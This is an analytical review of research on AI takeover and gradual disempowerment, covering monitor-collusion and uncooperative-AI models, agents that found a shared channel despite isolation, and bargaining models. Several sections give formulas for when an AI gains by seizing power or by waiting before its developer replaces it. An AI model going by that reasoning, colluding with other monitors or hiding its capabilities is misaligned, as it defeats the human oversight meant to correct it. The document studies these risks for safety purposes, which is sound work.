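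The two groups are almost identical, and an observer who saw only their everyday behaviour couldn't tell them apart. A long record of small, contained failures is therefore weak evidence that a large one is impossible. The scenario still depends on two unproven claims: that influence-seeking AIs will be common, and that people will let themselves become too dependent on automation to recover.

### Christiano's warning in 2026

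Christiano has since become much more worried about the near future. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes at length from his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, where he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. If AI development continues as fast as possible, he puts the risk at "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real figure is lower, because governments may slow development.

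In the interview with Patel that month, Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions that would significantly slow them down. He has an unusually good view of the industry, and in September he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes his statement from the time that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His figures are personal judgements, and other well-informed people give much lower ones.

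Christiano's definition of takeover covers both a single AI system and many. His 2019 essay assumes that companies and governments have already put AI to work throughout society, which he wrote becomes less likely as progress gets faster. With fast enough progress, he expected the same problems to arise inside one AI company instead of across the world, which would look more like the familiar picture he was arguing against. His recent warnings fit this faster version better, because a takeover within a year or two would leave little time for AI to spread through armies and power grids. Even a takeover that began inside one company could involve thousands of copies of a model.

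### Evidence on coordination

Experiments have begun to test how groups of AI agents reach agreement and how outsiders can change it. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, gave populations of language models a simple coordination game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents tried to pick the same word from a list without knowing who the other was. They remembered only their recent rounds. Once the whole population had settled on a word, the experimenters added committed agents that always used a different word, and measured how many it took to make everyone else switch. They combined simulations with a mathematical model of large populations.

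The share of committed agents needed to replace one word with another depended heavily on the pair of words. In populations of one DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% was enough for one change, but the reverse change took more than 63%. Some populations switched without any committed agents, while others didn't switch no matter how many there were. Similar experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%.

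An attacker could sometimes get around a high threshold by first moving the group to a third word. In one DeepSeek population, a change that was impossible directly could be made in two steps. Fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate word reduced the total number of committed agents needed. But because such routes exist, testing a group of agents against one kind of pressure may not reveal how vulnerable it is to another.

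These experiments were quite different from a takeover. The words were labels for emotions and similar categories, and the agents had nothing to lose by switching. The experimenters told them to match each other, and every population was made up of copies of a single small model that anyone can download. An AI asked to join a rebellion would have to overcome its training and risk its developer shutting it down. The experiments do show that a group's agreed behaviour can look stable and still collapse under pressure from very few members.

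Carlsmith's coordination advantage requires AI systems to communicate, and there is also some evidence that they can do so even when developers try to isolate them. Flint and colleagues cite a case in which agents that were supposed to run in isolation discovered a channel they could share. Within hours they developed conventions for using it, and within days they agreed on a course of action outside their assigned tasks. Developers who plan to prevent coordination by isolating agents can't assume that the isolation will hold.

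### Whether several AIs are safer than one

Despite these dangers, having several superintelligent AIs might be better than having one, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in *The Polarity Problem*. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, but if many survive, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side. People might then keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do in international politics.

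The argument relies on the AIs' values being independent of each other. If developers all use the same training method, having many AIs might be no better than having one. A 10% chance of alignment might then mean a 10% chance that the method works and nearly every AI is aligned, and a 90% chance that it fails and almost none is.

The case for having several AIs also relies on power staying divided. Suppose ten equally strong AIs fight until one wins, and only one of them is aligned. Tullock's formula gives the aligned AI a 10% chance of winning, the same as before. If the other nine combine their strength and the formula's exponent m is 4, its chance falls to about 0.015%. Several AIs are safer only if they settle into a lasting balance in which the aligned ones have something to bargain with.

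Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also recognise the danger that AIs might fight each other for a long time and harm people in the process, but they still tentatively judge that several AIs would be safer.

They also ask which outcome is more likely, using a simple model of two AIs. The first starts to prepare an attack as soon as it is capable of one, and the second becomes capable after a lag and then prepares a defence. The first AI wins outright if

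attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose the attack takes 30 days to prepare and the defence takes 3. If the lag is 15 days, the second AI is ready on day 18 and survives. If the lag is 60 days, the attack comes before its defence is ready. The time AIs take to become capable doesn't matter as long as it is the same for both. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attacks may well be quicker to prepare than defences, at least when neither side has invested much, and that the lag may be longer than the attack time. Both conditions would favour a single winner, so the outcome they consider safer, in which no single AI wins, may be less likely.

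### A tipping point among monitors

A balance between AIs that starts out safe can change as some kinds of AI spread faster than others. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) is mainly about bargaining between people and AI, but it includes a model of this process. In the model, each variant of AI grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. Aligned variants leave a share x to humans, and misaligned variants leave nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction s of its resources, so on average it loses sq. Misaligned variants spread if sq is less than x, because they then lose less to monitoring than aligned variants leave to humans.

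This changes if the monitors are AIs from the same population. A misaligned monitor doesn't report other misaligned AIs, so when a share z of the population is misaligned, the detection rate falls from q to q(1 − z). There is then a tipping point at

z = 1 − x/(sq)

Below it, misaligned variants die out, and above it, they take over the population.

Suppose aligned AIs leave 20% of their resources to humans, the sanction is 80%, and the detection rate is 50% when every monitor is honest. The tipping point is 1 − 0.2/0.4, or 50%. When 40% of the AIs are misaligned, they keep 76% of their resources on average while aligned ones keep 80%, so the misaligned share shrinks. When 60% are misaligned, they keep 84% and their share grows. Just past the tipping point, at 51%, misaligned AIs grow only 0.5% faster than aligned ones in each round, but at 90% they grow 20% faster.

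The tipping point also falls if AIs get better at hiding. If the detection rate drops from 50% to 30%, the tipping point drops from 50% to 17%, and a population in which 20% of AIs are misaligned would go from recovering to deteriorating without any change in the AIs' goals. At a detection rate of 25%, the tipping point reaches zero, and even a single misaligned AI could start to spread. Mohseni argues that detection could get worse because capable AIs may benefit from concealing what they can do, and recommends monitors from outside the population they watch.

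Mohseni's model also weakens the case for relying on a minority of aligned AIs. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, 90% of the AIs are misaligned. That is far past the tipping point with the numbers above, and the aligned AIs would dwindle because they share their resources with people while the misaligned ones don't.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that AIs spread according to the resources they keep. Today developers decide which AIs to copy, and they can retire one that misbehaves, which Mohseni counts as a sanction. The assumption would fit much better if AIs ran their own businesses and paid for their own computers. Misaligned monitors also probably wouldn't always protect each other, since they might have different goals and gain from turning in their rivals.

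### EleutherAI's model of AI that builds AI

In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a more detailed model of a narrower process, the work of building new AI. The model divides AI labour into cooperative work, which helps people oversee and correct AI, and uncooperative work, which makes AI harder to oversee. Each kind of work tends to produce successor systems that do the same kind. A single AI system can do both.

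Uncooperative work comes either from uncooperative AIs or from humans and cooperative AIs that produce it by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. According to EleutherAI's plain-language summary, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, almost all of it currently comes from leakage. Humans and cooperative AIs also develop ways to detect and fix misbehaviour, while uncooperative AIs develop ways to evade detection. AI also gets harder to monitor as it becomes more complex, even without deliberate evasion.

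If u is the uncooperative share of AI labour, k the leakage rate, r the rate at which uncooperative work reproduces itself relative to cooperative work, and f the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have learned to fix, then new uncooperative work is proportional to

(1 − f)(k(1 − u) + ru)

once AI labour is so plentiful that human labour no longer matters. The fraction f isn't constant. A larger uncooperative share means less work on monitoring and more on evasion, so f falls as u rises.

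EleutherAI estimated the starting values from public data. Developers' tests and monitoring suggest that about 2.5% of AI behaviour is visibly uncooperative. If the tests and monitoring detect half of all uncooperative behaviour, the true share is 5%. The central estimates are k = 6.2% and r = 1, which means that neither kind of work reproduces itself better than the other. With these values, the uncooperative share rises slowly and settles at about 25%.

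The uncooperative share of AI labour stays at about 25% once it reaches that level. For every 100 units of labour, the 75 cooperative units produce about 4.7 units of uncooperative work and the 25 uncooperative units produce another 25, for a total of 29.7. By then developers can fix only about 19% of misbehaviour, down from 28% at the start, so 24.1 units remain. Some fixes block the work instead of correcting it, which reduces total output to about 96 units and leaves the uncooperative share at about 25%.

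Small changes make a large difference to this result. If uncooperative work reproduces itself 3% or 4% better than cooperative work, its share eventually approaches 100% instead of settling. If it reproduces itself 30% worse, or if leakage is half the central estimate, the share stays below 10%, EleutherAI's threshold for high risk. Tripling the effort spent on monitoring would also keep the share below 10%, as would fixing known problems about six times faster. Faster fixes alone could never get it much below 8%, because developers can't fix problems they haven't found. When EleutherAI varied the uncertain values together, the share stayed below 10% in 35% of the simulated futures.

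This tipping point differs from the one in Mohseni's model, where the outcome depends on how many AIs are misaligned at the start. In EleutherAI's model, starting with fewer uncooperative AIs doesn't help in the long run, because leakage keeps producing more. The outcome there depends on whether leakage, self-reproduction and monitoring stay within certain limits. Both models allow a long period in which little seems to change, followed by one in which recovery is very hard.

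EleutherAI's model tracks changes against the growth of AI labour instead of calendar time, so faster AI progress brings the same changes sooner. At the growth rate EleutherAI assumes, AI labour overtakes human labour after about a year, and the uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years later. This timetable may already be too slow, because it assumes that AI speeds up developers by only about 20%, well below METR's later findings at Anthropic.

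The weakest assumption is that all misbehaviour reproduces itself. Most misbehaviour today doesn't. For example, an AI that cheats on a programming task doesn't usually make its successors cheat. EleutherAI expects this to change as AI does more of the work of building AI, but if only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5% instead of 25%. The estimate could also be too low. If opportunities for uncooperative AIs to spread come and go, a short period with many opportunities could do lasting damage. Allowing for large swings in these opportunities cuts the proportion of simulated futures below the 10% line from 35% to 20%.

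An uncooperative share of 25% would not itself be a takeover. EleutherAI designed the model for a world where cooperative AI is a large majority, so the model leaves out what might happen once cooperative and uncooperative AIs are closer in strength. Developers might respond to so much misbehaviour by moving resources into safety, or the uncooperative AIs might stop hiding and start to fight.

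## How control could pass to AI without an attempt to seize it

People could still lose control in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe even if none of the AI labour in EleutherAI's model worked against human oversight. Their account does not depend on a misaligned AI or on a steep curve for the odds of takeover.

### Why institutions have served people

Economies, states and cultures respond to human interests partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people. Employers need workers who are healthy enough and willing to work. Governments need taxpayers to fund them and soldiers to obey them, and film studios need audiences. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence, though nobody designed it as a safeguard, is a large part of why institutions have treated people as well as they have.

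AI weakens the dependence on people whenever it does a job better or more cheaply than a person. Suppose ten haulage companies each spend 60% of their budget on staff, and one of them replaces everyone with AI at a quarter of the price. Its costs fall by 45%, and the other nine have to copy it or lose their customers. If an owner keeps the human staff out of loyalty, the change is only delayed until the company fails. Competition also puts pressure on how decisions are made. If an AI can adjust prices every minute, a company that waits for a weekly meeting will lose money, so its managers end up approving the AI's choices without time to examine them.

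Earlier machines also replaced workers, who mostly found other jobs that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could compete with people at almost every kind of mental work, including any new jobs it creates.

People could become richer even as control passed to AI. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans live well but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their basic needs. Relative disempowerment could become absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy.

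Culture has also depended on people, because ideas have had to spread through human minds. An idea that ruined everyone who held it would tend to die out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and respond to most of what circulates, harmful ideas could spread without that limit. AI companions could also replace some of the friendships and organisations through which people form opinions and act together.

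A loss in one of these areas makes losses in the others harder to repair. Voters might ask their government to protect human jobs, but the companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and persuasive media. The government may also want automation because it competes with other states.

### From taxes on wages to taxes on AI profits

Taxation is the clearest case of people losing political power because they have lost economic power. The table shows an imaginary country that taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. At first, 60% of its income goes to workers, roughly the long-run figure that Kulveit and colleagues give for the United States. AI then doubles national income but does most of the work.

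| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Profits | 40 | 160 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 12 |
| Tax from profits | 8 | 32 |
| Total tax revenue | 26 | 44 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 27% |

The government's revenue rises by 69% even though wages fall by a third. Before the change, a policy that cut everyone's earnings by 10% would have cost the government about 7% of its revenue. Afterwards, the same policy would cost it less than 3%. A finance minister choosing between universities and power stations for data centres now has a strong reason to choose the power stations.

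People can still vote at this point, but the government loses much less by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets its income from oil or another resource instead of from its people's work. Rentier states need their citizens' consent less and often give them little say.

The comparison with oil states has limits. Norway grew rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it was already a stable democracy before it found oil. Today's democracies might keep their elections too. But Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, police and serve in the army. A state that used AI for all of this work would depend on its citizens less than any oil state does.

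The army matters most if the government restricts people's rights. Rulers have to worry that troops will refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and automated forces would remove that worry. People would then keep the right to vote only as long as those in charge, or the systems they relied on, allowed it.

### Getting what people can measure

The first half of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes another way for people to lose control slowly. Machine learning works best on goals that developers can measure quickly. Many things people care about are hard to measure, so developers use a stand-in, or proxy.

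For example, a city might tell an AI to reduce the number of reported crimes. If the AI has weak tools, the easiest way may be to prevent crime. For a much more capable system, it could be easier to make crimes difficult to report or to persuade people that they are safe. The city could respond by adding a survey of victims, but the system might learn to influence the survey. Christiano expects people to keep up with such problems for a while by improving the metrics and banning the worst abuses, until the systems become too complicated for people to tell whether things are really going well.

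In the comments on his essay, Christiano said he wasn't imagining AI that kills people at this stage. He thought developers could probably train systems to act in ways that looked acceptable to human reviewers on video. The videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong, because seeing the problem would require understanding facts too complicated for people to follow.

Organisations have always chased bad measures, as schools do when they teach to the test, and societies have mostly coped because a journalist, a competitor or an angry parent eventually notices the problem. Christiano's argument therefore holds only if AI gets better at hitting targets faster than people get better at checking the results. AI could help with the checking too. Carl Shulman argued in the same discussion that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and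 undo most of the damage. If they had already lost the power to do that, he expected them to lose nearly all control over the future. He therefore thought a long period of partial control was unlikely.

The failure Christiano describes happens because people cannot tell AI what they really want. The one Kulveit and colleagues describe could still happen if that problem were solved.

### What the account assumes

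The argument depends heavily on AI being able to do *nearly all* human work. Suppose a hospital needs both diagnosis and surgery, and AI makes diagnosis almost free while only people can operate. The hospital can treat more patients, so it needs more surgeons and may have to pay them more. Human wages could stay high as long as only people could do some essential work, then collapse when AI learned to do the last of it. Several years of steady wages would be weak evidence against the argument.

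For control to pass this way, competition also has to move faster than regulation. A country could tax AI or reserve some jobs for people, but it might then fall behind countries that don't. If its economy grows at 3% a year and a rival of the same size grows at 8%, the rival's will be 2.6 times as large after 20 years. The slower-growing country might still be able to defend itself, as North Korea does by using nuclear weapons to deter far richer countries. But deterrence wouldn't keep its companies in business or stop its most ambitious people from leaving.

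The third assumption is that people can't agree to hold back together. A chief executive who sees that automation is doing harm can shut down one department, but competitors will keep automating. An industry-wide agreement would protect its members from each other, and a treaty could do the same for countries. Both would need enough monitoring to catch cheating, which would become more rewarding as AI improved.

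Finally, the loss of control has to be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues think it could become effectively irreversible because people would have lost the income, skills and political influence needed to reverse it. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates one way this could happen. In the simulation, governments let AI direct money and staff towards whatever crisis is attracting the most attention. Experts who work on slower problems leave or move to emergency work, and officials rely more on AI because they are less able to judge for themselves. Once that ability falls below a certain threshold, rebuilding it takes more than any institution is willing to commit.

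In the simulations, human institutions reach the threshold after 15 to 20 years. Measures such as a formal right to contest AI decisions delay it to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it. Sahoo chose the equations that produce these figures and assumed that the threshold exists. Countries have rebuilt governments and armies from very little after wars, though they had people who remembered how to run them or foreigners who could help. To preserve people with this experience, Sahoo recommends giving long-term institutions budgets that are protected during a crisis and requiring human deliberation on some decisions even when it is slower.

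### Evidence from conversations with AI

Many people will work alongside AI before it replaces them, and some already let it make personal decisions for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

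One Claude model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model graded the rest for the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with the AI's, or hand the AI a decision that should reflect the user's own values. In a comparison with human graders, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one step of theirs on a four-step scale.

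The grades mostly measure potential for harm, because a transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values or does afterwards. A doctor, who controls the medicine and explains the illness, has similar potential to disempower a patient, but a good doctor doesn't abuse that power. Losing a skill doesn't by itself count as disempowerment. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation can still get where they want to go.

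Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), which would be 76,000 a day at 100 million conversations a day. The AI sometimes told users that elaborate theories about people spying on them were definitely true. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use.

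Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or made accusations because of them. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the AI had written and immediately regretting it. These are probably underestimates, because most people who regret something don't go back to the chatbot to say so.

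Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend by grading more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of this, because the rate also rose within those topics. But the increase may reflect a change in who leaves ratings, or users becoming more willing to discuss their problems.

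Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with potential for disempowerment. They even liked the ones that had misled them, presumably because they hadn't noticed. Their ratings fell well below average only when they had acted on the AI's advice or moral judgement and showed signs of regret.

The researchers then tested a preference model, which scores answers during training by how much people are likely to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get an AI to take over a decision or confirm a false belief, and used the preference model to select from up to 32 answers to each. This selection did not change the rate of disempowering answers much, so training on such scores might leave the problem roughly as it is.

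These findings are weak evidence about whether companies and states will stop needing people. A chatbot that flatters a lonely user hasn't gained control of anything, and the study couldn't track users across conversations. The ratings matter more, because they suggest that some people will give up control willingly and enjoy it. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that people working with AI could outcompete people working alone even if the results reflected human values less well. Much economic and cultural work could then gradually diverge from what people want while humans still appeared to be doing it.

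### The fall in the labour share

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, so it is a more direct measure of how much the economy depends on them. In the United States it fell in 2026, as the theory predicts for a country where AI is replacing people. But the labour share can also fall without anyone losing a job. If wages grow by 3% in a year and national income grows by 6%, a labour share of 60% drops to 58.3%, even though every worker may be better off.

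The AI boom could have lowered labor's share of income without replacing any workers. Companies that sell chips and computing power can make enormous profits with few employees, so their growth lowers the average share across the economy. Economists have also blamed earlier declines on imports, weaker unions and the market power of large companies, all of which long predate AI that can do office jobs.

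Some measures of the labour share count only what employers pay their staff, while others add an estimate for the self-employed, which makes the share several percentage points higher. Comparing a narrower figure with the long-run 60% would make the fall look much bigger than it was. Even a low labour share wouldn't mean that AI had gained any control, since the profits may all go to human shareholders.

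### Whether people would resist

Jedlička argues, partly from history, that accounts of a gradual transfer leave out meaningful opposition. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička concedes that both movements were short-lived. But many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Unions in the creative industries have already gone on strike for rules on the use of AI.

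Public reactions also depend on what people believe. Layoffs that the public blames on AI could start a political movement whether or not AI caused them, just as a rumour can destroy a healthy bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of companies and workers who depend on the industry for income, facing a resistance movement of people who have lost jobs or autonomy. The expectation of very powerful AI could cause an abrupt break in society before the AI arrived, which Jedlička calls a social singularity.

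Countries would probably react differently. Jedlička expects the European Union's labour protections and China's control over its economy to produce different results from America's lighter regulation. Early choices can also be hard to undo, as with the 1846 law that set the width of Britain's railway tracks. A worldwide and permanent loss of control would require very different societies to reach the same outcome.

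Kulveit and colleagues say that a state with AI-enhanced security forces could contain a revolt. Jedlička says they treat this possibility only in passing. The criticism is fair, because a state would have to automate its forces before the revolt began, and during the transition police officers and soldiers might share everyone else's grievances.

The rest of the critique is less damaging. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's idea that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Kulveit and colleagues can accept this and reply that competition pushes people to adopt technology they would rather not use. Resistance also has to last and spread widely enough that countries which restrict AI don't lose business to those that don't. Strikes work best while employers still need the strikers, so resistance would be most effective early, when the danger was hardest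 to see. Unrest might even speed up the transfer of control by giving governments a reason to automate the police. Jedlička makes a quiet, uniform loss of control look unlikely, but people could still lose control amid turmoil.

### Whether owners and voters would keep control

A harder objection is that AI systems don't own anything. Most shareholders today know little about what their companies are doing but still make money from them. If AI ran every company, human owners would still receive the profits and could spend them as they liked. Voters would also keep some power. If millions of people went hungry while companies built more data centres, a politician who promised to share the wealth should win easily.

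Someone who takes this view can accept most of the gradual account and still expect humans to stay in charge if AI is honest enough not to deceive its owners about what it is doing, the law bars it from owning property, and no world war makes caution seem suicidal. The most likely bad outcome would then be rule by a few very rich people, which would be terrible for everyone else but would not be an AI takeover.

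Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital won't protect people from disempowerment. Ownership gives people legal rights, but they still need other people or machines to explain what is happening and carry out their instructions. If AI does all this work, the owners may have little real influence. *What failure looks like* describes investors who try to use their growing wealth to change the world, but whose advisers only manipulate them into believing they have succeeded.

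One of Kulveit's co-authors has since replied to the three conditions, saying that serious disempowerment could happen even if none of them failed completely. He expected the limit on AI's rights to weaken first, in practice if not in law, because competition would reward companies that let AI make decisions. An AI doesn't need to own a company to control it if the human director signs whatever it recommends. He added that AI could manipulate people without lying outright, and that politicians already leave some harmful policies in place because their incentives discourage change.

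These replies show how owners could stop exercising control, but it is less clear why they couldn't take it back. A shareholder who has ignored a company for years can still vote to replace its board. If the AI would obey the new board, only competition would keep owners from taking back control, and a small group of owners might fairly easily agree to stop competing. If the AI would disobey or mislead the board, then it is misaligned, and the account depends on the danger it was supposed to do without. Gradual disempowerment is therefore most convincing where ownership is widely spread and competition is fierce, or where AI is not entirely trustworthy.

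### How gradual loss could make a seizure easier

The same co-author has said that much of his interest in gradual disempowerment comes from his belief that it increases the risk of a takeover. He compared it to a race between AI developers, which also makes a takeover more likely by discouraging caution, and acknowledged that the original paper has little about the connection.

Tullock's contest formula shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an attacker's strength depends on the share of the world's important systems that AI runs, the defenders' strength depends on the share that people run, and the formula's exponent, m, is 4.

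| Share of important systems that AI runs | Chance that a takeover attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 16% |
| 60% | 84% |
| 80% | 99.6% |

The AI is equally capable in every row. The example assumes that all the AIs act together and can turn everything they run against people, so it exaggerates the danger from any single model. It also leaves out the loss of human skills. If nobody remembers how to run a power grid by hand, shutting down the AI could do almost as much harm as leaving it in charge.

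People or AI systems might soon take advantage of a gradual loss of control. In the discussion of *What failure looks like*, Christiano said the period in his first scenario could be quite brief, with AI systems taking over perhaps a year or so later. He had focused on that period because it was the last time people could have done something about the problem. Shulman could also imagine AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan's AI and robot army stayed under human control.

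A fast takeover could also come first. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi agrees with Kulveit and colleagues about the danger but warns that things could go wrong earlier and more dramatically, especially if the first attempt to align a superintelligent AI fails. He thinks gradual disempowerment would still be a major threat to a world that avoids these early failures, and he knows of no good solution to it.

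## How the shape of the curve affects deals and the choice to fight

An AI that could seize power might still do better by working for people, trading with them or waiting. People could fight an AI early, make a deal with it or stop its development. The best choice for each side depends partly on how quickly the odds of a successful takeover rise.

### When an attempt is worth the risk

An AI deciding whether to seize power, as Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* describes it, faces much the same choice as the employee who could steal $10 million from her company. If it weighs the outcomes as a careful gambler would, it gains by attempting a takeover only when its chance of success exceeds

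p* = (Q − F) / (S − F)

Here Q is the value the AI places on the status quo, S is the value of a successful takeover (less whatever it dislikes about the means), and F is the value of a failed one. If Q is 0.3, F is 0 and S is 1, then p* is 30%.

Treating the AI better raises p*, the chance of success above which it would fight. If Q rises to 0.6, the AI needs a chance above 60%. Making failure worse also raises p*, which is 65% when Q is 0.3 and F is −1. But an AI that expects its developer to delete it soon has little to lose. With Q at 0.05 and F at 0, it would fight with a chance of success just over 5%.

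Carlsmith recalls Bostrom's example of an AI that wants to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to check that it has succeeded. If the AI is already 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists, even a 1% risk of losing it in a failed takeover would make the attempt a mistake. The example works only if the AI gives up and risks almost nothing by trying to take over.

If F is 0, dissuading an AI with a 50% chance of taking over means offering it something worth half as much as ruling the world. At 99%, the offer has to be worth 99% as much. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith therefore thinks that rewards for cooperation make little difference to an AI that is too dominant, though they can matter to weaker ones. He is more hopeful about AIs whose wants are short-term or easy to satisfy. An AI that had no use for more than 1% of the world's resources would gain nothing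 by seizing the rest. The reward also has to depend on good behaviour, since the AI might otherwise use it to help take over, and the AI has to believe that people will deliver it.

A better offer delays an attempt for longer when the curve is flatter or capability grows more slowly. On the logistic curve with k = 2 and capability growing by one unit a year, raising p* from 30% to 60% delays the moment when an attempt becomes worthwhile by about seven and a half months. If k is 0.5, the delay is two and a half years. If k is 2 but capability grows ten times faster, the delay is 23 days.

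An AI whose odds of winning have passed p* may still prefer to wait for better ones. Suppose it values winning at 1 and both losing and being replaced at 0. Its odds are 40% now and will be 90% next year, but there is a 50% chance that its developer will replace it first. Waiting is then worth 0.45 and attacking now is worth 0.4. If the chance of replacement is 60%, waiting is worth only 0.36, so attacking now is better for the AI. A steep curve therefore gives an AI that expects to survive a reason to wait, but rapid progress may also lead developers to replace their models sooner.

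Even near-certain success might not justify an attack. A reader's comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that takeover could be easy and still not be worth it, because an AI could get most of what it wants through work and trade. If fighting would destroy 5% of the prize and compromise would bring the AI 96% of it, compromise would be better even if the AI were certain to win. The commenter concedes that this doesn't address a lawful, peaceful transfer of control.

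### Why conflict usually ends in a deal

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is normally a peaceful division that both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon built the bargaining model of war on this idea in 1995. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a simple version in which two sides divide something worth 1. If they fought, the war would destroy a fraction d of it and the winner would take the rest. The first side, which would win with probability p, will accept any share of at least p(1 − d), and its opponent will concede anything up to p(1 − d) + d.

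If people have a 60% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of what is at stake, both sides prefer any deal that gives people between 48% and 68% to fighting. If people have only a 5% chance, the range is 4% to 24%. Better odds for the AI mean worse terms for people, but they don't cause a war by themselves.

Wars still happen, mainly because the two sides disagree about the odds or can't trust each other to keep a deal. Powell points out that even when a prize can't be divided, the sides could draw lots for it, weighted by their chances of winning a war. They would get the same odds without the destruction, so the difficulty is making the loser accept the result.

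In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this model to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He leaves out far stronger AI because it would lose almost nothing by fighting people, just as people lose almost nothing by stepping on an anthill.

### Disagreement about the odds

Goldstein expects people and AI to disagree about who would win a war more often than human enemies do. AI test scores don't translate into chances of victory, and there has never been a war between people and AI to learn from. The two sides may also analyse the same evidence differently. Many people might assume that AI will always be an obedient tool and put their own chance of winning at 100%, which would give them no reason to bargain.

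When war would destroy 20% of the prize, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125%. If each side thinks it has a 65% chance, for example, each insists on at least 52% of the prize.

A steep curve makes this kind of disagreement more likely near even odds, because a small error about capability produces a large error about the odds. Suppose the AI's true capability gives it even odds, but people underestimate that capability and the AI overestimates it by the same amount. On the logistic curve, bargaining fails once their estimates are about 1/k units apart. If capability grows by one unit a year, that gap is about six months of progress when k is 2 and two years when k is 0.5. But capability also passes through the middle range of a steeper curve more quickly, so the danger doesn't last as long.

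Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better. This would help with honest mistakes, but Powell notes that learning more about an enemy can also lead to war. In 1939 Britain fought partly because it had become more certain that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy Hitler.

### Fighting before the odds get worse

The other obstacle is a commitment problem. An AI whose power is growing may sincerely agree to a deal today but have strong reason to demand better terms later.

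Suppose people and an AI divide a pot worth 1 in each of two rounds. A war in the first round destroys 20% of both pots, and the winner takes the remaining 1.6. People have a 90% chance of winning a war in the first round but only 20% in the second. Fighting in the first round is therefore worth 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 to them. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole first pot. In the second round, the AI could expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from a war, so it won't accept less, which leaves people at most 0.36. Peace is worth at most 1.36 to people, so they do better by fighting in the first round.

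The war is worse for both sides than splitting the second pot equally. The AI expects to gain only 0.16 from fighting, so it would happily promise people half of that pot. People would then have 1.5 in total, more than they expect from fighting. But they know the AI could get 0.64 in the second round by threatening war, and nothing would force it to keep its promise.

If the human chance of winning falls only to 70%, the AI can expect 0.24 from a war in the second round, so peace can be worth up to 1.76 to people. Even if the AI drives the hardest possible bargain in that round, people can still get the whole first pot and 0.56 of the second, which is more than they would get by fighting.

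Smaller shifts in power can cause war when more of the future is at stake. In Powell's version with endless rounds and very patient sides, the declining side attacks if the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − d, exceeds d, where d is the share of what is at stake that war destroys. If war destroys 20%, a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If war destroys half, no fall is large enough.

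Goldstein thinks large shifts in power are likely because AI improves with more data and computing power, sometimes gains abilities suddenly, and may come to improve itself. The AI could also foresee an attack by people and strike first. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney sees the same problem between states racing to build superintelligence. Goldstein proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and limiting AI's role in improving AI.

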